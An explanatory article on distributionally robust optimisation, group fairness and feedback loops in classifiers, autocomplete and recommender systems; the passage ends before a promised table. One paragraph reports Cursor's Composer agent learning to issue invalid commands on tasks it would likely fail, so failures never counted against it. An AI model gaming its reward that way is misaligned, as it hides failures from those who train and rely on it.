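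Nobody has to search through all those mixes, because an equivalent formula, the *dual*, uses only individual losses $\ell$:

$$\min_{\eta}\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\ell - \eta)_+^2\right]} + \eta$$

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero, so users with losses below the threshold $\eta$ contribute nothing. The formula squares any excess over the threshold, so a user whose loss is 3 above it counts nine times as much as one whose loss is 1 above it. *DORO* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) gives the constant as $C = \sqrt{1 + (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2}$.

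The dual also makes training practical. For a fixed $\eta$, the company only has to minimise an average of squared excesses, so gradients from small random samples don't have the bias that Levy and colleagues describe. It can try several thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest value of the whole formula.

How useful the guarantee is depends on how losses vary within groups. Suppose 90 of 100 users have a loss of 1 and the other ten have a loss of 3. The average is 1.2, and with $\alpha_{\min}$ at a tenth, the worst-case loss is exactly 3, the loss of the ten. Now suppose one of the 90 has a loss of 20 instead, perhaps because their data are garbled. The worst mix puts about nine tenths of its weight on that one person, and the worst-case loss rises to 18.4. This is still a valid upper bound on the ten users' loss of 3, but it is very loose, and training will mostly focus on reducing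 the loss on the garbled example.

Some of that looseness comes from using a larger radius than necessary. No group with a tenth of the users can be farther than 9 from the whole population, so a radius of 9 would be enough, and it would lower the ceiling to 7.3. The tail mean gives an even tighter ceiling of 4.7, the average of the ten highest losses. Zhai and colleagues prove that the tail mean is never looser than the ceiling from chi-squared DRO with the original radius.

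To stop the loop, the protection has to last from one round to the next. Hashimoto and colleagues show that if the worst-case loss stays low enough, and enough new users belong to the group, the group's share of users stays above $\alpha_{\min}$ and the next round protects it too. The required loss depends on the retention function, which companies rarely know. The researchers concede that the condition is hard to check in practice.

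### A simulation and an autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data. Two groups start with 1,000 users each. The software draws a straight line to sort each user's data into one of two classes, and the users it misclassifies leave. One line works well for both groups, but the best line for either group alone is no better than guessing for the other.

With ordinary training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs, but with DRO it stayed at about 80 per cent. Even when a group had shrunk to 1 per cent of users, DRO kept that group's accuracy at 75 per cent, although the researchers had set $\alpha_{\min}$ to 20 per cent.

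The autocomplete study used 366,361 tweets in two dialects, which the paper calls African-American English and Standard-American English. An earlier project had estimated which group each writer belonged to. The researchers trained ten bigram models, which predict the next word from the current one. They trained five on the average loss and five with DRO, setting the African-American share of the training tweets at 10, 40, 50, 60 or 90 per cent.

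They then collected 1,000 responses from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Each worker retyped ten tweets in one dialect, clicking on an on-screen keyboard while one of the ten models suggested words. Afterwards the workers rated how happy they were with the task from 1 to 5, which served as the measure of satisfaction. They also said whether they would use the suggestions for their own writing, which stood in for retention.

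DRO raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English. Under the retention equation, a group with a steady retention rate $\nu$ settles at $b/(1-\nu)$ users, so going from 0.7 to 0.85 would double the group's eventual size.

But the researchers only simulated users leaving and coming back. They used curves fitted to the survey answers, because a live experiment would have cost too much. They also assigned the tweets instead of recruiting speakers of the two dialects, so a worker retyping African-American English may never have used it. The results show how workers reacted to help with typing someone else's words, and their answers about how happy they were with a paid task may also reflect feelings about the keyboard or the pay.

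Under DRO, workers using the minority dialect were unexpectedly more satisfied than those using the majority one, and more likely to stay. Written comments suggested that workers cared more about help with slang than with common words. The training loss treats both kinds of word alike, so it only partly matched what workers valued.

A later experiment, *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024), did recruit people from different cultures. It asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write short English texts, some of them with suggestions from GPT-4o. The suggestions made both groups more productive, but they helped the Americans more and pushed the Indian participants towards American ways of writing. This shift could hide a problem from a company that retrains on its users' text, because users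 who stay may supply less of the writing that would make the model suit them. The study didn't test whether anyone would stop using the tool.

### Outliers and badly chosen fairness constraints

Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that DRO can't distinguish mislabelled or malicious data from a badly served minority, because both produce high losses. They also call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. The people DRO protects may not belong to the demographic groups known to suffer discrimination.

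The first problem was serious. Zhai and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Even for the worst-served group, chi-squared DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, at 67.3 per cent against 68.8. It worked well after they removed the 1,000 training examples that an ordinary model fitted worst, but did badly again when they flipped a fifth of the remaining labels. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, chi-squared DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 54 to 68 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 95 to 84.

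Zhai and colleagues' fix, DORO, discards a small share of the examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies DRO to the rest. It beat plain DRO for the worst-served group on all three data sets. The danger is that it may discard the minority's examples. On CelebA, the best share to discard was about 0.5 per cent, and the smallest group made up only about 0.8 per cent of the images, so there was little room for error. The results also depended on group labels. Training didn't need them, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose among the finished models because they found no satisfactory way to choose without them.

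Fairness constraints can make the loop worse. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019), in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, combined the same retention equation with a system that accepts everyone who scores above a threshold. They compared four rules:

| What must be equal for both groups | Effect on the groups' shares when errors drive people away |
|---|---|
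| The threshold | Any gap in retention grows |
| The share of people accepted | Any gap in retention grows |
| The false positive rate | Any gap in retention grows |
| The average loss | Shares settle at the ratio of newcomers |

Under each of the first three rules, the two groups' thresholds must rise or fall together. As one group grows, minimising the average loss moves its threshold towards the best value for that group, which moves the other group's threshold away from its own. In simulations, a group could end up as a small minority even when it had more newcomers than the other.

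Equalising the loss works in this model because people leave in response to their loss. If rejected applicants leave whether or not the decision was correct, a different constraint would be needed. In the −1 and +1 example, equal losses mean keeping $\theta$ at 0, which keeps the two groups equal in size. But equal loss only preserves the ratio between groups. A company could also equalise losses by raising the better-served group's loss to match the other's, and then both groups would shrink together.

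### Evidence from real products

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 found parts of this loop in real products or language models, but none followed the whole loop in a deployed product and showed that retraining drove a group away.

The clearest figures on departures come from a commercial music platform. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, studied about 410 million interactions there and counted users as lost after 30 days of inactivity. Nearly half of the users who mostly played less popular items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. This doesn't prove that poor recommendations drove them away, since people with niche tastes might leave more often anyway.

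The researchers then fitted a mathematical model of the loop to the data, and in simulation the niche listeners disappeared. In one of their artificial examples, both groups used the service more at first, and then the niche group gradually left, so early results can be misleading.

Departures can also change who joins. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a steady supply of newcomers, which keeps some minority users in the data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a model in which current users influence who signs up. In this model, a platform that starts with two nearly equal groups can settle with one reduced to a small fraction.

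There is evidence that people use AI tools in general less where they work badly. In *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries*, Misra, Zamir and colleagues (2025) found that the share of people using AI was about 20 per cent lower in countries whose main language has little text online than in other countries, after adjusting for income, internet access and similar factors. Amplification would widen this gap, but they found no significant change between 2024 and 2025, though one year is a short time to look for it.

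Users may also stay but switch languages. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot from 2024. English was unusually common where models handled the local language badly, and African languages were almost absent. A retention figure would count a Swahili speaker who writes in English as a satisfied user, but that person's logs would contain no Swahili for the model to learn from. Models have improved in many languages since then, and the study can't show why people chose English.

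*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) tests the retraining step in a setting where people who leave one chatbot can move to another that suits them better. The researchers trained pairs of identical language models on artificial feedback, 90 per cent of it from Democrats for one model and 90 per cent from Republicans for the other. The two models in each pair then gave different answers to between 12 and 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree. So feedback from a different audience can change a model's answers, at least when the split is this extreme.

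The code editor Cursor has the fastest retraining cycle of these examples. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, and the company retrains it on which suggestions people accept. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day and that each retraining cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. In their simplified description, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. Showing a suggestion therefore raises the expected score only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

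The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate, so they accepted about 1 per cent more suggestions in total. The company gives no breakdown by type of user. If people who program in a rare language accepted only a fifth of suggestions, this reward would favour showing them none. They would then have nothing to accept or reject, so they would give no feedback that could improve the model for them.

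Cursor later had a similar problem with Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. The company fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures, much as a team can score departed users at zero.

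Data from users who leave can do harm even when the company keeps that data. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested a small language model that learned each night from conversations with simulated users. Some of these users gave up and thanked the model for trying before they left. In three of five runs, the system that judged the conversations counted one to three of these goodbyes as successes on the first night. The model learned from those failed attempts, and its exam scores fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. In the other two runs, its scores reached 55 and 57.

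## Text and image classifiers: average accuracy and the worst-served group

DRO is easier to test on classifiers, models that sort pictures or texts into categories, than on live products, because the data stay fixed and no users leave. Researchers can also label every example with its group, train the same network once on the average loss and once on the worst group's loss, and compare the errors.

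### A shortcut that works for 95 per cent of the images

Classifiers often fail small groups because they learn a shortcut, a feature that usually goes with the right answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) mentions a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific markers in chest X-rays instead of on the lungs. Such a detector can keep a high average score as long as the test X-rays come from the same hospitals. It would be most likely to miss pneumonia in patients at hospitals where the disease is rare.

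Sagawa and colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds to study the problem. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, putting 95 per cent of the waterbirds on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds on land. The classifier has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. The training images fall into four groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
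| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

(The full counts come from Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, whose table has "land" and "water" the wrong way round.)

A classifier that used only the background would get 95 per cent of these images right and every image in the two small groups wrong. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the data, so misclassifying all of them lowers average accuracy by about one point.

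With ordinary training, a standard image network was 97.3 per cent accurate on average but 60.0 per cent accurate on its worst group. Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two other data sets. On CelebA, where the task is to identify blond hair and blond men are the smallest group, average accuracy was 94.8 per cent and worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent. On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and words like "never" usually indicate that it does, the figures were 82.5 and 65.7 per cent.

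### The group DRO algorithm

Group DRO keeps a weight for each group, and all the weights start equal. The computer then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and measure the loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on that example, with the size of the adjustment proportional to the group's weight.

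Suppose there are four groups and $\eta$ is 0.1. Three groups have a loss of 0.1 and the fourth has a loss of 2.1. After each group has had one turn, the fourth group's weight has risen from 25 to 29 per cent. After ten turns each, it would be 71 per cent if the losses stayed the same. In practice, the extra weight lowers the fourth group's loss until another group has the highest loss and starts to gain weight instead.

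An earlier algorithm picked the worst group at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5 per cent to the training time.

Group DRO weights groups by how badly the model does on them, not by how small they are. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues found that it raised the worst group's accuracy to 77.7 per cent, from 66.4 per cent with ordinary training. Sampling every group equally often, which adjusts only for group size, gave 64.8 per cent, slightly below ordinary training.

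### Why large networks needed restraint

Group DRO did little at first, because large networks can memorise their training data. By the end of ordinary training, the networks classified at least 99.9 per cent of the training examples in every group correctly. The average loss and the worst group's loss were then both almost zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to improve, and the failures appeared only on new images.

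So Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder. One method was a penalty on large parameter values, known as an $\ell_2$ penalty, which they set to 10,000 times its usual strength for Waterbirds and 1,000 times for CelebA. The other was to stop training early, after a single pass through the images. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in per cent:

| Data set | Training method | Usual settings | Strong penalty | Early stopping |
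|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Ordinary | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI | Group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

On the two image data sets, the same restraint made ordinary training much worse for the small groups. The network could no longer fit every training image, and errors on a group of 56 images barely change the average. With early stopping, ordinary training on Waterbirds misclassified 93 per cent of the worst group, yet its average accuracy was still 93.8 per cent. Group DRO's average was only 0.6 points lower.

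Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding $C/\sqrt{n}$ to each group's loss, where $n$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent and lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

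### WILDS: reviewers and online comments

Waterbirds is artificial, and its designers knew which shortcut to look for. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets from real applications. In one of them, a model predicts the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, and each reviewer counts as a group. The training data contain 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data contain 75 reviews from each of a separate set of reviewers. The main score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile of accuracy.

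With ordinary training, accuracy in predicting ratings was 71.9 per cent on average but only 53.8 per cent for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12 to 100 per cent.

Koh and colleagues calculate that chance accounts for 6.5 of the 18.1 points in that gap, because the 10th percentile would be 65.4 per cent even if the model were equally accurate for every reviewer. Some reviewers' ratings may also be hard for any model to predict. For example, one of the sample reviews gives a pair of shoes five stars while complaining that they fade very quickly.

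Group DRO didn't help the 10th-percentile reviewer, whose accuracy was 53.3 per cent. The gap narrowed to 16.7 points only because the average fell to 70.0 per cent. The new reviewers don't fully explain this result, because the 10th percentile also fell, from 57.3 to 55.8 per cent, among people whose other reviews were in the training data. One possible reason is that the losses the algorithm uses are very noisy, because each of the 1,252 groups has about 200 reviews.

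The CivilComments task is to detect toxic comments on news articles. Koh and colleagues check accuracy separately on toxic and harmless comments that mention each of eight identities, such as Muslim, Black or female, which makes 16 groups. (The groups depend on what a comment mentions, not on who wrote it.) The results were:

| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
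| Ordinary | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Toxic and harmless comments sampled equally | 89.8% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 89.9% | 70.0% |

Group DRO helped a lot here, but training the model on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments achieved nearly all of the same gain without it.

Group DRO with only two groups, toxic and harmless, still flagged as toxic about 28 per cent of harmless comments that mention Black people, compared with 7 per cent of those that mention Christians. The researchers therefore split both groups by whether a comment mentions Black people, which gave the 70.0 per cent in the table. Accuracy improved slightly on comments that mention Black people but fell on some others, including harmless comments that mention LGBTQ people.

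Group DRO beat ordinary training on only one of the ten data sets, CivilComments. But most of the others test models on hospitals, countries or other sources missing from the training data, and group DRO was not designed for that.

### When DRO gives the same classifier as ordinary training

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, had already raised a more basic objection to DRO without group labels, which includes the chi-squared version in the autocomplete study. They proved that if the loss counts errors, the classifier with the lower average error also has the lower worst-case error, unless the worst-case error is already 100 per cent.

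To see why, suppose the worst mix can give each person up to five times their usual weight. A classifier that is wrong about 10 per cent of people then has a worst-case error of 50 per cent, and one wrong about 12 per cent has a worst-case error of 60 per cent, whoever those people are. Now suppose the first classifier's errors all fall on one group that makes up a tenth of the population, and the second's are spread evenly. DRO without labels ranks the first classifier higher, as the average does. Group DRO ranks the second higher, because its worst-group error is 12 per cent and the first's is 100 per cent.

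In practice, networks train on a smooth loss that also depends on how confident each wrong answer was. For two-class problems, Hu and colleagues show that a solution to label-free DRO is also a solution to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalizes large errors more heavily. This can make the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making it more accurate when the mix of people changes. This objection is weaker for systems that predict a number, since their users may care about the same loss the system trained on.

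Hu and colleagues proposed restricting the possible mixes using knowledge about how the population might change. Group DRO does this with group labels. It can only reweight a whole group at a time, correct and incorrect predictions alike, so it matters which group the errors fall in.

### Throwing data away

Idrissi and colleagues asked whether group DRO was worth the trouble. Their main rival method discards examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent:

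| Data set | Ordinary | Discarding data | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 85.6 | 86.9 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 68.9 | 78.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 71.8 | 69.9 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.8 | 80.5 |

Training after discarding data came within two points of group DRO on average and was about seven times faster. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a partial explanation by proving that balancing the groups can help a simple linear classifier when extreme values are common in the data.

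MultiNLI provides the strongest case for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words appear in too few of its sentences to be a dominant shortcut, so the model still needs the rest of the data to learn the task. Equalising group sizes discards most of that data, whereas group DRO can keep it and adjust the groups' weights only as much as their losses require.

The 85.5 per cent for ordinary training on Waterbirds is far above the 60.0 that Sagawa and colleagues first reported. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the model with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by between 10 and 24 points, depending on the method. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy dropped to 65.6 per cent on average, below the 73.5 that ordinary training reached when they chose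 by worst-group accuracy. A team that can label only a small validation set may therefore gain more from using the labels to choose a model than from any special training method.

### Outliers and wrong labels

Hu and colleagues' point about steeper losses fits what happened when Zhai and colleagues ran label-free DRO on the COMPAS reoffending data. The loss fell steadily while accuracy jumped up and down, so training was minimizing the objective as intended, but outliers dominated that objective. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the algorithm for DORO, Zhai and colleagues' remedy, is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating a mean.

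Group DRO averages losses within each group, which limits the effect of one bad example but not of many. It also weights every example in a group equally, so it can't give mislabelled ones less weight than the rest.

One response is to weight each example separately, as *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) does. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) chooses the weights using a small set of examples with carefully checked labels. Its worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers mislabelled up to 40 per cent of the other examples, because the method reduced the weight of nearly all the mislabelled minority examples to almost zero. The method depends on the small set being correctly labelled.

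### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods need fewer group labels than group DRO and do about as well on the standard tests. The first four results below, for the worst group on Waterbirds, come from *SAGE* (2026), and the last two from *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025).

| Method | Group labels it needs | Worst-group accuracy |
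|---|---|---|
| DFR | Validation images only | 92.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 89.9% |
| DISC | None | 88.7% |
| CnC | Validation images only | 88.5% |
| DRO on the tail mean | None | 73.1% |
| Ordinary training | None | 64.9% |

DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer of a network that has had ordinary training, using a small set with equal numbers from each group. It works so well that it suggests the network had already learned to recognise the birds, and only the last layer relied too heavily on the background. Training on the tail mean scored about eight points higher than ordinary training, but its results varied by about seven points between runs.

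The ranking of the best four methods is weak evidence of which is better. They are within five points of each other, whereas published figures for ordinary training on the same images differ by 25 points, depending on how researchers tuned it and chose the final model. Methods described as using "no labels" may also still use group labels outside training. In the comparison in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025), even the methods that train without group labels used them to pick the final model.

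Group DRO sometimes helps even when its labels describe the wrong groups. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the label "male" in CelebA with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant traits, such as smiling. Group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent accuracy on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7 with the right labels and 37.8 for ordinary training. But lipstick is a good proxy for sex in photographs of celebrities, and other substitutes may not be as good. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried many ways of dividing the same data and found that some made group DRO less accurate on the worst group than ordinary training.

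Delzer and Bender ran a harder test, with very little data and an extremely strong shortcut. The method that worked most consistently, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no group labels. It makes small changes to images until the classifier's prediction changes, then adds altered images to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the answer. The other methods they tested, including group DRO and DFR, need group labels, and an automatic labelling tool worked poorly when the smallest groups had very few examples.

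Delzer and Bender's validation data were also as skewed as their training data, which is what a company would normally have. They found that choosing settings and final models became unreliable with only a handful of minority examples to check against. Waterbirds is a much easier test, because its validation set has as many waterbirds on land as on water.

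## Recommender systems: average engagement and users unlike the majority

A recommender picks a few films, products or posts for each user out of thousands or millions. The right picks differ from person to person, whereas each picture or text in the classifier tests had one correct label. The recommender learns mostly from what other people did, so it usually works best for people who resemble many others. Users are unlikely to notice a problem, since they see only their own lists.

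### How a recommender learns from other people

Most recommenders use *collaborative filtering*, which assumes that people who liked the same things in the past will keep doing so. The data form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item and an entry wherever a user bought, watched or rated something. Nearly all of the table is empty. In Retailrocket, a dataset from an online shop, 22,178 users and 17,803 products have 364,943 interactions, which fill less than a thousandth of the table.

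To fill in the rest, a typical model gives each user $u$ a list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$, and predicts the user's interest as

$$\hat y_{ui} = p_u^{\top} q_i$$

Training adjusts a recommender's parameters until the items people chose score above the items they didn't. In *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023), Roger Zhe Li explains that the people who supply most of the data have the most influence on this training, so users with unusual tastes get worse recommendations. This problem is known as *mainstream bias*.

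Popular items also have more influence on the training loss. A film with 10,000 viewers contributes 10,000 terms to the loss, while one with ten viewers contributes ten, so the model learns little about the obscure film and its errors there barely raise the loss. Active users count for more too, unless the designer first averages the loss within each user's history.

Recommender systems give users with little history a list close to what the average person wants. Suppose 90 of 100 users want film A, the other 10 want film B, and the service can recommend only one film to each. A newcomer clicks on something that B's fans are three times as likely as A's fans to click on. The odds that this person wants B rise from 10:90 to 30:90, so A is still the better guess. A second such click makes the odds even, and only a third makes B the better guess. A's fans get the right film from the start. Each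 guess is the best one for the average user, but a person with unusual tastes has to supply more evidence before the guesses suit them.

The designers of a feed also have to decide what counts as a good recommendation. Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024) describe the usual design in *From Models to Systems*. Separate models predict whether a user will click, apply, share and so on, and the system ranks items by a weighted sum of the predictions. They list Meta, LinkedIn, X, Pinterest and Spotify among the companies that state or suggest that they use some version of this design. The weights are usually the same for every user, partly because setting them by demographic group raises legal concerns about unequal treatment.

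A single set of weights can fail a minority even if every prediction is right, in which case an audit of the prediction models would find nothing wrong. Suppose job advert A has a 50 per cent chance of a click and a 2 per cent chance of an application, while advert B has chances of 20 and 10 per cent. For 90 of 100 users, a click is worth one point and an application two, so A is worth 0.54 points to each of them and B 0.40. For the other ten, an application is worth ten points, so A is worth 0.70 and B 1.20. Showing everyone A gives a higher average than showing everyone B, 0.556 against 0.48, though the ten would be better off with B.

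### Who gets the worse lists

Most of the evidence comes from offline tests. Researchers hide some of the items each user chose in the past, train the recommender on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear near the top of the user's recommendations. *Recall@100* is the share of hidden items that appear in the first 100 places. *NDCG@20* gives more credit for higher places. With one hidden item, it is $1/\log_2(r+1)$ if the item has rank $r$ in the first 20 and zero otherwise, so first place scores 1 and third place scores 0.5.

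Early studies compared demographic groups. *The demographics of cool* (2017) found that several methods were more accurate for dominant groups, which raised the methods' overall scores without any added benefit for other users. In 2018, Ekstrand and colleagues found differences in accuracy between men and women on two data sets and between age groups on one. In *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson repeated the study and found that recommendations got steadily worse for older users and were worse for women than for men. But users' activity and the popularity of their choices also strongly predicted accuracy. Both differed between demographic groups, so the gaps by age and gender may partly reflect differences in taste and activity.

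Abdollahpouri and Burke (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, grouped film viewers by taste into "niche", "diverse" and "blockbuster-focused" users. Many algorithms recommended mostly popular films, even to users who preferred obscure ones. A replication with readers, *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022), found that most algorithms were less accurate for people with niche or diverse tastes. These readers are not a small group, since around 83 per cent of users had profiles in which at least a fifth of the books were unpopular.

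Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, compared the most active 5 per cent of Amazon shoppers with everyone else. On grocery data, a neural recommender's F1 score was 36.0 per cent for the active shoppers and 12.5 per cent for the rest. F1 combines the share of the ten recommendations that were right with the share of wanted items that were recommended. The badly served group here is the majority, so an improvement for them would show in the average.

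Rare tastes and short histories are different problems. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, found that film viewers with longer histories tended to watch more obscure films (a correlation of magnitude 0.82). So the system often had the most data on viewers with niche tastes, but still served them badly.

However, neither taste nor activity reliably predicts which users will get the worst recommendations. On films, Wen and colleagues measured a recall of 0.193 for niche viewers and 0.457 for blockbuster viewers, but on Amazon books, niche readers had the highest recall of the three groups, at 0.153. *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation* (Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer test on Retailrocket, in which shoppers with mixed tastes had a slightly lower NDCG (0.210)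 than niche shoppers (0.214), while those who preferred popular products scored 0.240. When shoppers were grouped by history length, the roughly 95 with the longest histories had one of the lowest scores, 0.088, compared with an overall average of 0.225.

Retraining can widen the gap. Wen and colleagues simulated ten rounds in which a recommender suggested 100 films to each user, collected feedback and learned from it. The relevance of niche viewers' lists fell from 0.3 to 0.09, but the average over all users stayed level. Niche viewers made up 20 per cent of users, so a rise of about 0.05 for everyone else offset their loss. Nobody left the service in this simulation, unlike the music listeners in Shashidhar and colleagues' data. The three taste groups supplied about equal numbers of ratings, so a shortage of data on niche viewers can't be the whole explanation. However, the feedback was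 artificial and assumed that niche viewers want unpopular films.

A real feed records reactions only to what it has shown, and these tests mostly share that limitation. *Measuring Fairness in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems with Missing Labels* (Dong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of videos. In each group, the feed shows 100 videos to people who like them. In one version, those people would have liked nothing else. In another, they would also have liked 100 unshown videos from the first group. The logs are identical, but in the second version the feed has missed half the good matches for the first group. The researchers, who work at TikTok and its parent company, prove that no analysis of the shown items alone can tell such cases apart. Their solution is to show a small number of videos at random. They were studying fairness to the people who make videos, but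 the same problem arises when a feed never shows a viewer their favourite subject.

### Re-ranking under a fairness constraint

One remedy leaves the trained model alone and rearranges its output. Li and colleagues start from a longer list for each user and pick the final ten items so as to maximise the total predicted preference, subject to a limit on the gap in F1 between active and inactive shoppers. They tried three definitions of "active" and usually reported large reductions in the gap. The table gives F1 in per cent for the neural recommender on grocery data, before and after re-ranking:

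| Top 5 per cent of shoppers by | Those shoppers | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of purchases | 36.0 → 20.8 | 12.5 → 15.0 | 14.5 → 15.5 |
| Total spending | 33.2 → 17.3 | 12.8 → 15.3 | 14.5 → 15.5 |
| Most expensive purchase | 22.8 → 15.8 | 14.0 → 14.8 | 14.5 → 14.8 |

The overall score rises in every row because the group that gains is much larger than the group that loses. In the last row, the top group loses seven points while everyone else gains less than one, which is close to levelling down.

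The rise in the overall score is surprising, because re-ranking uses the same predictions as before and a constraint only removes options. The constraint probably brought in new information, since calculating a user's F1 requires knowing which items they wanted. Rahmani and Dehghan (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, include Li and colleagues' method among those that assume access to this information, which a live service doesn't have when it builds a list.

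In their replication, Rahmani and Dehghan used estimates from the training data instead. They ran the method on eight data sets with six recommenders and two definitions of the advantaged group. How well it worked depended heavily on the type of product and on how they defined the groups. A real shop would therefore probably see smaller improvements than those in the table.

### Reweighting and DRO

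The other remedies change the training. The simplest gives each group a weight in inverse proportion to its size. Group DRO goes by each group's loss instead, but Wen and colleagues found that those losses jumped around from one batch of data to the next, because small groups appear in few batches. Their version, *streaming DRO*, smooths the loss of each group $g$ before updating its weight:

$$\tilde L_g^{(t)} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde L_g^{(t-1)} + \alpha L_g^{(t)}$$

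A small $\alpha$ such as 0.1 worked better, so each new batch moves the estimate only a tenth of the way. The table gives recall@100:

| Data | Training | Blockbuster | Diverse | Niche | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Ordinary | 0.457 | 0.261 | 0.193 | 0.356 |
| Films | Weighted by group size | 0.460 | 0.260 | 0.192 | 0.357 |
| Films | Group DRO | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.218 | 0.358 |
| Films | Streaming DRO | 0.451 | 0.288 | 0.222 | 0.365 |
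| Books | Ordinary | 0.129 | 0.123 | 0.153 | 0.130 |
| Books | Weighted by group size | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.130 |
| Books | Group DRO | 0.132 | 0.151 | 0.160 | 0.142 |
| Books | Streaming DRO | 0.139 | 0.152 | 0.161 | 0.146 |

On books, weighting by size gave extra weight to niche readers, who were the smallest group but already had the best recommendations. This improved their recommendations further and made the largest group's worse. Streaming DRO raised the lowest group score by about 15 per cent on films and 13 per cent on books. The score for blockbuster viewers fell slightly on films, while all three groups gained on books.

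Acharya and colleagues compared these methods with training on the tail mean, which needs no group labels. They sorted the Retailrocket shoppers both by taste and by length of history. Group DRO can use only one set of groups at a time, so they trained it once on each. The scores are NDCG@20:

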